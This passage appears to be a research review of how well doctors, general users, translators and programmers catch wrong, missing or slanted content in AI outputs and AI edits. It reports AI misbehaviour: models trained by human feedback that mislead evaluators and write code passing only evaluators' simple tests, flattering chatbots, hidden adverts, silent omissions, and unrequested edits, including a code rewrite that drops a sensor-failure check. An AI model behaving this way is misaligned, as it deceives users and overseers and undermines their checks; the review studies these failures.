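| Spelling | 14 | 77% | 64% | 54% | 65% |
| Left and right confused | 18 | 88% | 75% | 57% | 73% |
| Other (dates, units, punctuation) | 12 | 77% | 65% | 23% | 55% |

Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions. (The paper's abstract gives 25% for one resident, but the detailed results give 42%.) Together, they caught 62% of the omissions and 65% of the other planted flaws. The margin of error on that three-point gap is about nine points, if we again treat the judgments as independent. Each radiologist raised false alarms on only 2% to 8% of the reports, so they didn't achieve these rates by flagging everything.

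Experience helped reviewers catch every type of error, but it helped no more with omissions than with other errors. Seniors caught 31 percentage points more of the omissions than residents did, and 37 points more of the other errors. If experts' main advantage were thinking of what should be there, the gap should have been larger for omissions.

However, the radiologists could mostly detect the omissions from the text itself. Shen and colleagues define an omission as a missing word or phrase, and one of their examples is "fracture" where the report should read "no fracture". Another report describes thickened sinuses with fluid in them but concludes "normal study". In both cases, a careful reader can find the error by comparing the description with the conclusion. The missing "no" also leaves a false statement in the report, so it is as much an overt error as an omission. These results suggest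 that missing words are no harder to catch than wrong ones when the remaining text contradicts itself, but they don't cover findings left out of both the description and the conclusion.

### How well experts catch wrong content

If experts struggle mainly with missing content, they should do well when all the errors are visible. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of clinical texts that are either correct or contain exactly one error. The error is always a wrong diagnosis, next step, treatment, drug or cause of disease. Some texts come from medical exam questions with a wrong answer written in, and others are real hospital notes in which medical students replaced a term with a similar but incorrect one.

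Two physicians read 569 of these texts and judged whether each contained an error. They were right 80% and 72% of the time. About half the texts contained errors, so flagging every text would have been right about 51% of the time. The physicians caught about 81% and 71% of the flawed texts, after weighting the results for each error type by how common it was. If the texts they read had the same mix of sound and flawed items as the full test set, their false-alarm rates were about 22% and 28%, which gives d' values of roughly 1.7 and 1.1.

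A reviewer can correctly flag a text without finding its error. On the hospital notes, the first physician correctly judged whether there was an error 76% of the time, but correctly identified which sentence was wrong, if any, only 42% of the time.

One of the exam texts described a tired, pale woman with heartburn, and its planted error was a stool test where the correct next step was an endoscopy. One physician marked the text as correct. The other objected that the woman had had no follow-up after a cervical biopsy, but did not notice the wrong test. A score based only on whether the physician flagged the text would count that objection as catching the planted error.

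In *MEDEC*, two doctors who were looking for errors, and knew that each text contained at most one, still overlooked between a fifth and a third of the errors. None of the errors were omissions, so the results can't show whether experts miss omissions more often.

Experts do considerably worse when the wrong content comes from a system they have learned to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced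 ones.

The evidence against each wrong suggestion was in the image, and these radiologists could usually rate such images correctly. So the low catch rates in Biro's experiment don't require an explanation specific to omissions.

### Why the catch rates can't be ranked

These studies differ in too many ways besides the type of flaw to show that doctors catch around 30% of omissions in AI drafts and 70% to 80% of wrong content.

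| Study | What the reviewers read | How common the flaws were | What counted as a catch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI replies, with the patient's message | 4 of 18 replies | An edit that removed the flaw | About 30% of omissions and 35% of overt errors |
| Shen and colleagues | Radiology reports alone | 64 errors in 100 reports | Identifying the error | 62% of omissions and 65% of other errors |
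| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Clinical texts alone | About half the texts | Flagging the text | About 81% and 71% of overt errors |

Biro's physicians were answering patients, while the other two groups were looking for mistakes. That difference alone could account for much of the gap between 35% and 71–81% on overt errors. Time may matter as well, since Shen's radiologists spent 109 to 193 seconds on each report (up to five hours in total), which is more time than most doctors can give a routine message. Scoring matters too, because a physician who suspected an error but couldn't identify it would get credit in *MEDEC* for flagging the text, but none in Biro's study for sending the reply unchanged.

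In *CARE* (2026), clinicians who had the source document beside the summary found 50.4% of omissions. Fox and colleagues consider that figure an optimistic upper bound.

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) also gave radiologists the original reports to compare with the AI versions. A language model had rewritten CT reports and inserted up to seven errors in each, and the radiologists weren't told which errors were planted. The number of errors they logged was 70% to 84% of the number inserted. Some of the logged errors may not have been among the planted ones, so the share of planted errors they caught could be lower. Many of the logged errors concerned certainty, such as a possible diagnosis that had become definite, so people who have the original do notice at least some silent edits of this kind.

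Corbière and colleagues meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they logged to be significant.

Experts don't agree on how many omissions there are to catch. *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of software that looks for omissions, had two clinicians independently review 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. Clinicians' judgments also differed when the *CARE* study used them to test its own omission detector. On one set of consultations, the detector's error measure for omissions was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

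The choice of answer key can therefore change a catch rate more than most differences between the studies. Suppose a third clinician reviewed the same 25 summaries and found only 50 omissions, all among the 71 that both clinicians had agreed on. The third clinician's catch rate would be 70% if scored against those 71 omissions, but 35% if scored against all 141.

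## General users given wrong, slanted or narrowed answers

People often don't know much about the subject they ask a chatbot about, whereas a doctor reviewing a draft usually does. Some experiments on general users are much larger than those on experts, but the experiments on slanted or narrowed answers have mainly measured whether the answers changed people's views or choices. Only a few tested whether people noticed the slant or narrowing.

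### Wrong answers to short puzzles

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave seven such puzzles to 1,372 people, most of whom could consult ChatGPT while they worked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

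When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result.

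The 73.2% covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, about half of those it got wrong. It probably also overstates the damage the chatbot did, because Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from the answer alone. Someone who worked through a puzzle and made the usual mistake counts as having surrendered. That mistake is very common. In the first experiment, people with no chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right.

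That experiment allows a rough estimate of the damage. People with access to the chatbot got 31.5% of puzzles right when it was set to be wrong, and they consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. Suppose that whenever they ignored it, they did as well as people who had no chatbot, which fits what the two later experiments found. Then the share they got right after consulting it was

*(31.5 − 0.472 × 45.8) ÷ 0.528 ≈ 19%*

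instead of about 46%. Wrong advice therefore cost people roughly 27 correct answers in every 100 consultations, although they followed it about 80 times in 100. On most of the other occasions they would presumably have been wrong anyway. Even so, they lost more than half of the correct answers they would otherwise have given.

These errors were unusually easy to check because that required no source document or special knowledge. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. The low catch rate fits the idea that people often barely check. If so, it would matter less whether a flaw is visible or silent.

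Shaw and Nave also recorded how often people rejected correct answers, so we can calculate d', which measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
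| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

The biggest improvement came when people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected twice as many wrong answers and slightly fewer correct ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. They still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Because people received the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which helped.

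The time limit seems to have removed people's ability to tell good advice from bad, but part of this effect may come from the scoring. Shaw and Nave marked a puzzle wrong when time ran out, so some of the "rejected" answers were probably unfinished. The limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice. But across the experiments as a whole, the share of cases in which people overruled wrong advice and found the right answer fell to 6.2% under the limit.

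People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The closest measure of whether people noticed a problem was their confidence. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% on average, against 65% without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, which measured confidence in each answer separately, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. This suggests that most people who followed wrong advice did not doubt it.

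Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work as evidence that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven logic puzzles can't support such a broad claim. Shaw was more careful in the PsyPost article *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, saying that the experiments are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

### Learning that an AI is unreliable

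A second set of experiments separates the effect of feedback from that of money. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers chose hard questions, and 90 students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about what guessing would achieve. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for.

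When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and a model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%, so people could not tell the two apart. Their reliance was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

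True claims were no more persuasive than false ones, except among people who were already very confident of their own answer. This is less surprising given that most people couldn't answer the questions, but it means that discussing them with the model did little to help people find out whether it was right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

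Feedback protected people best in both sets of experiments, but a silent alteration doesn't provide any, so people will often lack it when the flaw is an omission. For example, an engineer who reads the pump summary without the 60 °C limit isn't told that the summary was wrong. The seal may fail weeks later, and the engineer may blame the seal rather than the summary.

A model's good record can also make users easier to mislead. Jones and colleagues had some of the models give correct advice in four conversations in a row and then argue for a wrong answer in the fifth. The model persuaded people who had learned from feedback that its earlier advice was right more often than chance would predict. Only 24 people were in this position, but it is the usual one for users of current chatbots, which are right most of the time.

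Even visible errors have only a modest effect on later use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Bid that would match the success rate |
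|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is based on the tool succeeding as often for the participants as it did in the demonstration. They might reasonably have expected to do worse, because they had to write their own instructions. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is 20 cents in the last column and only 6 cents in the actual bids. People relied on the tool too little when it was good and adjusted too little as it got worse. Failures on easy diagrams didn't reliably put them off more than failures on hard ones (23 cents against 25).

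Anthis and colleagues told participants about every failure, so the experiment doesn't measure whether people detect errors. But if clearly labelled failures lower a bid by only a few cents, unlabelled ones presumably do even less to correct a person's trust.

### How people behave when they let errors through

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used AI text in their own work, unlike the experiments above, in which people answered questions or placed bids. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people from two universities who ranked survival equipment, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave them false details in each task. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, but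 the chatbot's version said cells. Participants had the article on the same screen, so they could have found all 11 altered facts by comparing the two.

The people who kept many of the errors behaved differently from those who kept few:

- In the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
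- In the article task, people who kept few errors tended to begin by scrolling through the article without using the chatbot. Some said they had formed a rough idea of their answer before asking for help.
- In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item, while others read its answer once and finished the list by themselves.

A small group of participants in the ranking task paused for a long time, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer. They may have noticed that something was wrong, but Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to defend its mistakes.

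The theory of omissions implies that readers should form an expectation before reading the output, because this gives them a list that the output hasn't influenced. But Liu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to read the article first. Careful people may both read the article first and check the chatbot's facts. If so, telling careless people to read the article first might achieve little.

The scoring also limits what the results show about whether people notice errors. In the article and travel tasks, the score was based on how many planted errors reached the participant's final text. A participant who cut the sentence about sneezing because the summary was getting too long would get the same credit as one who spotted the mistake. People who paste whole paragraphs will also keep more errors almost automatically, so the link between pasting and overreliance comes partly from how overreliance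 was measured.

People whose only job is to judge answers can also miss errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several anonymous chatbots over three rounds. They often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass.

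### Training on human approval

If people approve well-written wrong answers, a model trained on their approval may learn to produce more of them. Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The model answered questions about a long passage and wrote short programs. Expert evaluators recruited from universities and a freelancing site judged its outputs from before and after RLHF.

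Training made the model more convincing but no more correct. Evaluators approved wrong answers more often after training, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. The catch rate, as the term is used in planted-error studies, fell by the same amounts. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

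The programs are especially relevant to silent changes. After training, the model sometimes wrote code that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to run but failed on other inputs. Such a program is close to a scoped answer because it solves a narrower problem than the user asked for, and nothing in it shows this. However, the evaluators had only a few minutes for each item, and someone with an afternoon to test the program would catch more of these failures.

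In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Jones and colleagues later found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success when their models tried to persuade people. They only had to instruct the models to argue for the wrong answer, not train them to mislead people, so a current model can be convincing and wrong without the kind of training that Wen and colleagues studied.

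### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can mislead without containing anything false, by changing the balance between praise and criticism. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then used another model to label each original and each summary positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

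An earlier version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* reproduces the example of a Samsung tablet review. The reviewer called the tablet fun, useful for the price, light, attractive and sometimes very fast, but complained about storage, battery life and connection problems and decided to return it. The LLM's summary mentioned the customisation options and apps, then listed the faults and the return. It left out the praise for the tablet's price, speed, weight and looks. The review was labelled neutral and the summary negative, although every statement in the summary had some basis in the review.

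It is debatable whether that summary is misleading. Someone who returns a tablet has judged it negatively, and the summary arguably conveys that judgment better than a "neutral" label does. A changed label is therefore evidence that the tone has shifted, but not proof that the summary will mislead a buyer.

To see how such shifts affect buyers, the team had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a positive AI summary and 52.3% after reading the original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. That difference of about 31 percentage points makes people 60% more likely to buy, not 32% more likely, the figure given in the paper's abstract.

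UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the team deliberately chose examples with extreme changes in framing. The experiment therefore shows how a large shift can affect a buyer, but provides little evidence about the effect of a typical AI summary. In the earlier version of the paper, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The models in both versions were mostly small, and several are now old, so these rates may not apply to current chatbots.

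Alessa and colleagues measured what people would buy but not whether they noticed the shift. They probably couldn't have, because someone who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with. Many shopping sites show the original reviews below the summary, so a real buyer could check, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone would.

### Suggestions with an opinion, and answers with an advert

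Users of a writing assistant see each piece of AI text and decide whether to accept it, which ought to make a slant easier to notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it to favour one side.

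People who wrote a post with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the view it was biased towards as people who wrote alone. Their answers to a later opinion survey also moved towards that view. Haste doesn't seem to fully explain this, because people who took their time over the post also ended up favouring that view.

Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Participants were more likely to notice the slant when the assistant disagreed with them, which suggests that people compare the suggestions with their own opinion rather than with the full range of arguments. A slant that matches their opinion would then be the least likely to be noticed, although it also has less scope to change their minds.

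*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, later extended this to subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty, in experiments with 2,582 people. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its bias. Reading similar arguments as ordinary text shifted attitudes less than receiving them as suggestions while writing, possibly because a person who accepts a suggestion has made the argument in their own name.

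People may also absorb a slant when they are only looking something up. Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale, studied this using AI answers about historical events. He told PsyPost, for its article *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he wanted to know what happens when people get into the habit of asking a chatbot about the world. His team was interested in *latent bias*, a slant in the model's answers that nobody asked for. In ordinary use nobody plants such a slant, so researchers have no list of flaws for scoring what readers notice.

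Readers can see the brand name in an advert woven into an answer, but the name doesn't show that somebody paid for it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its replies. They divided 179 people among versions with no adverts, labelled adverts and unlabelled adverts.

Participants had difficulty detecting the adverts, and rated the unlabelled version's responses higher. When they learned about the advertising, they described it as manipulative, intrusive and less trustworthy. Their reaction shows that their earlier approval depended on not knowing. If they had noticed the adverts and not minded, telling them should have made little difference. User ratings would therefore be a poor way to find out whether adverts are spoiling a chatbot's answers.

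### Censored and partial answers

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from an answer that leaves out a sensitive part without saying so. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia answer questions about political figures. They call a refusal or an error message "hard censorship" and an answer that omits or plays down key facts "soft censorship". They found both, mostly adapted to the provider's home audience, though models rarely used both heavily.

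Noels and colleagues compared answers from different models but didn't test readers, so their study doesn't measure how many users notice omissions. Their method suggests why few might. They could identify a missing fact because they had answers from many models about the same person, in six languages, whereas a user who asks one chatbot in one language has only one answer. Someone who already knows that a politician went to prison will notice if the biography leaves it out, but that person has less reason to ask.

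A model that treats a request as risky may also give a partial answer instead of refusing, explaining the general principle but leaving out the practical details. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The type of response affected people's opinions far more than their reason for asking.

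They recommend partial answers on this basis, and they make a strong case that such answers are better for the user's mood. But they measured what people thought of the response, not whether people knew what it had left out. People may have liked partial answers because some information is better than none, or because the answers didn't feel like refusals. Only the second reason would involve a failure to notice the omission. To separate the two, researchers could ask participants after each response whether it had answered the whole request, and compare their replies with a list of what it left out.

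A partial answer is a silent alteration if the user isn't told what is missing. A user who reads "I can explain how this works but not give the quantities" knows to look elsewhere for the quantities. The engineer who wants the pump running at 75 °C by next week also needs to know what an answer leaves out. A reply that covers only the new seal narrows the request without telling the engineer. One more sentence noting that it ignores the deadline would make it an honest partial answer.

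### Noticing a slant and resisting it

None of these experiments gave the same people both visible and silent flaws. Shaw and Nave, Jones and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues tested wrong content, and Wen and colleagues tested wrong answers and faulty programs. The studies of reviews, writing assistants, adverts and partial answers tested changes that don't require a false sentence. Comparing the two sets of results can't show which kind of flaw people miss more, because a puzzle answer is either right or wrong, while a slanted summary has no single sentence to reject.

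The studies also differ in what they measure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI errors, separates scepticism, verification and reliance. Several of the studies it lists measured only reliance, including one that gave members of the public a language model as a medical assistant. A person can rely on a wrong answer they never doubted, or one they doubted but couldn't check.

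Among the studies of silent alterations, only those of writing assistants and adverts asked people what they had noticed. In both cases, most people missed the problem or struggled to see it. Even these answers are uncertain, because some people will say the suggestions were unbalanced only after the survey question makes them think about it. Others may have sensed a slant while writing and forgotten it. Researchers could estimate the false-alarm rate by asking users of an unbiased assistant the same question and counting how many report a slant.

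Noticing a bias doesn't guarantee protection from it either. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants, before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased, and their attitudes still shifted. A slanted answer is harder to discount than a puzzle answer known to be wrong, because the person still has only one side's arguments in mind and has to guess how much to adjust.

In the school-merger experiment by Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, opinions became less lopsided once people had read the missing arguments. Supplying the missing content may therefore work better than telling people about a bias, at least when someone knows what is missing.

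## People checking documents, translations and code that a model has rewritten

A person who asks a model to correct a report, translate a manual or fix a program already has the original, so comparing the two versions would reveal every change, including every cut. Catching important changes therefore depends on whether people make the comparison and recognize which differences matter.

### How often models change what nobody asked them to change

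Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran the broadest test of document editing in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models long series of editing tasks in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They used edits that can be undone so that experts didn't have to mark the results. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference from them counts as damage.

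Each series had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The scoring software compared content rather than wording. In a recipe, the score stayed the same if 200 g of butter became 0.2 kg, but fell sharply if it became 800 g.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Series with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
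| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The top three models lost about 25% of the content on average. Newer models have since replaced them and probably score higher, given the gap between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, which were released 16 months apart. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and gives the loss for strong models as 19–34%, compared with less than 1% for Python programs. It adds that commercial products can reduce the damage by checking their own work. That is plausible, but GPT 5.4 did slightly worse with the basic set of tools that Laban and colleagues tried.

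The damage from a single edit is much smaller. The top three models lost 3–6% in the first round trip, and one of the two edits in that trip was one ordinary users would have no reason to request. Most of the loss came from a few bad round trips. GPT 5.4 lost 10 points or more in about one in seven of its first round trips, and often nearly nothing in the others. A user who checks the first few edits and finds them sound could easily stop checking before a serious error occurs.

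Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly corrupted content that stayed in place. If that continues, better models will leave reviewers with fewer omissions and proportionally more silent edits. An accountant can detect many deletions by counting the entries in a ledger, but counting won't reveal a changed amount. Laban and colleagues also used counts to separate deletion from corruption, so if a model dropped one entry and invented another, they would have recorded only corruption.

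Tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, caused more damage than local changes. They are also the hardest to check line by line, because every entry has moved. Longer documents also lost more of their content. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but only 60% at 10,000 tokens.

A newer model does much better on short, single edits. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and seven other systems on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making a word bold or adding labels to a chart. Opus 5 completed 87.1% correctly, while three people doing the same tasks averaged 82.8%. Of its 59 valid but incorrect documents, one contained an unrequested change and four had a change in the wrong place, together less than 1% of all tasks. The true rate could be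 higher because the evaluation checked only selected properties of each document.

An unrequested change to code can make it harder to review even when the code still works. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both repairs passed the tests. On average, the models changed about 20% of the function beyond what the repair required. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced this to 13%, and slightly more of the repairs worked. Three experienced developers who compared pairs of working repairs nearly always found the smaller one easier to review.

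Models also edit text that has no errors. *CLFEC* (2026), a test of proofreading in Chinese professional writing, included error-free passages. One system made 1.094 edits per 100 characters in them, or about 11 in a 1,000-character article. This fell to about four when the model had to list its tasks before starting.

Long documents give a model more chances to change the meaning. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a model rewrote 28 whole research papers, and none passed checks that the original claims were preserved. The failed rewrites changed hedges, qualifications on claims of novelty, or the distinction between what the researchers intended and what they had achieved. When the team switched to polishing one paragraph at a time, 70.5% of the edits it could check passed. At that rate, a ten-paragraph rewrite would pass only about 3% of the time, so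 28 failures out of 28 isn't surprising. Some rejections were probably mistaken. A second AI checker disagreed with the first on 13% of the items it rechecked, and the human audit couldn't catch mistaken rejections because it covered only edits that had already passed.

All these studies measure how much a model alters a document, not whether a user would notice. Software or researchers found the changes by comparing the output with a known answer, which the user may never do.

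### Fluent translations with something missing

Translators were correcting machine output, a job known as post-editing, long before chatbots arrived. Around 2016, translation software changed from assembling stored phrases to using neural networks, which produce much smoother sentences. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) had two annotators mark the errors in both kinds of output. Their counts give these rates:

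| Words with an error, per 1,000 | Phrase-based system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Any fluency error | 167 | 51 |
| Any accuracy error | 96 | 73 |
| – Mistranslation | 75 | 54 |
| – Omission | 9 | 13 |

The neural system was better overall and made fewer mistranslations, but it left out more. Omissions made up 10.4% of all its marked words (49 words), compared with 3.5% (35 words) for the other system. These counts are small, and both systems are far older than current language models, so the rates are only of historical interest.

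The change in the mix of errors matters more for reviewers. A translator who checks a clumsy sentence against the source may also find an unrelated omission in it, but has no such reason to check a smooth sentence that is missing a condition such as "above 60 °C".

The post-editors who produced the *LangMark* (2025) collection of corrected translations had instructions to compare each machine suggestion with the source, and a list of typical errors that included omissions. But they also had to keep as much of the machine's text as possible, which made the draft their starting point.

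It is harder to establish whether post-editors catch these errors. *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* examined texts from the European Commission's translation service, where a second translator revises the first one's corrections. When the first had corrected a mistranslation, a wrong term or a problem of style, the second was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. The researchers took this as a sign that the machine's wording had influenced the first translator. But some sentences are hard to translate and would need repeated correction anyway. An omission that both translators missed would leave no correction to study.

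The same research then tracked the eye movements of professional translators as they read sentences with these three types of error. *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT* (2022) compared 30 of those professionals with 30 students, and found that competence affected how people recognised and corrected the errors. The planted errors were wrong or unsuitable words, so neither experiment measured how often people notice omissions.

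Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) used eye tracking to measure effort as 25 professionals and 27 students corrected machine translations from English into Spanish. Neither the type of software nor professional experience made a significant difference to how long the work took, but both groups' eyes rested more briefly on the neural output. That could mean it was easier to read, that people checked it less carefully, or both. Researchers would need to record what the translators missed to tell which explanation is right. The error scheme in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) would suit this because it has separate codes for omissions, additions and distortions.

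### Polished prose that no longer means the same

Writers know what they meant to say, which should help them notice when a model has changed it. But this knowledge could also make changes harder to notice, because writers who expect to read their own argument may not see that a sentence now makes a different one. Similarly, when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah.

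In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise essays on self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021. The models often changed an essay's conclusion, even when asked only to correct the grammar.

One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct the grammar, made three changes to the meaning:

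| Change | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|
| The comparison now says the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits | By noticing that this contradicts the conclusion |
| "Perhaps" has gone | Only by comparing with the original |
| America is now unready only "until we can implement them efficiently" | By comparing, or by the writer remembering that they set no such condition |

The reversed comparison is the largest change, but it is also the only one a reader could find without seeing the original. Without "perhaps", the sentence is still grammatical and sounds more confident, and many readers would think it better written.

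Some of the changes in this study were partly requested. Along with the instruction to correct grammar, the models received comments on the essay from an expert, who could ask for new evidence or better reasoning. A model that followed those comments would have disobeyed one instruction to carry out another. But the comments can't explain all the changes, because the models also changed the essays a great deal without them.

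The students never saw the revised versions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have objected. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a chatbot found theirs, but they were about as satisfied.

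Their essays were also 69% more likely to take no side. People chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm view, who would have written neutral essays anyway, may have relied on it more. The result therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot blurred people's opinions without their noticing. The researchers asked about voice and creativity. A direct test of whether writers noticed such changes would ask them whether they had meant to make each claim in the finished text.

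The recipient of a polished message is less able than the writer to notice what changed, because they usually don't have the original. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) examines how polishing hides a writer's hostility. In one pair of comments, the more hostile writer came across as less toxic than the other after a model polished both. A moderator who sees only the polished comments can't tell from them which writer was more hostile.

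### A missing check in tidy code

Suppose the pump's control software contains this Python function:

```python
def start_pump(pump, rpm):
    temp = read_temperature(pump)
    if temp is None:
        raise SensorError("no reading")
    if temp > 60 and not pump.has_new_seal:
        raise SealError("fit new seal first")
    pump.run(rpm)
```

The engineer asks a model to give `temp` a clearer name, and receives this:

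```python
def start_pump(pump, rpm):
    temperature = read_temperature(pump) or 0
    if temperature > 60 and not pump.has_new_seal:
        raise SealError("fit new seal first")
    pump.run(rpm)
```

The new version is shorter and its seal check still works. But if the sensor fails and returns no reading, `or 0` sets the temperature to 0 °C and the program starts the pump.

| Sensor reading, old seal fitted | Original | Rewritten version |
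|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | Starts the pump | Starts the pump |
| 70 °C | Refuses | Refuses |
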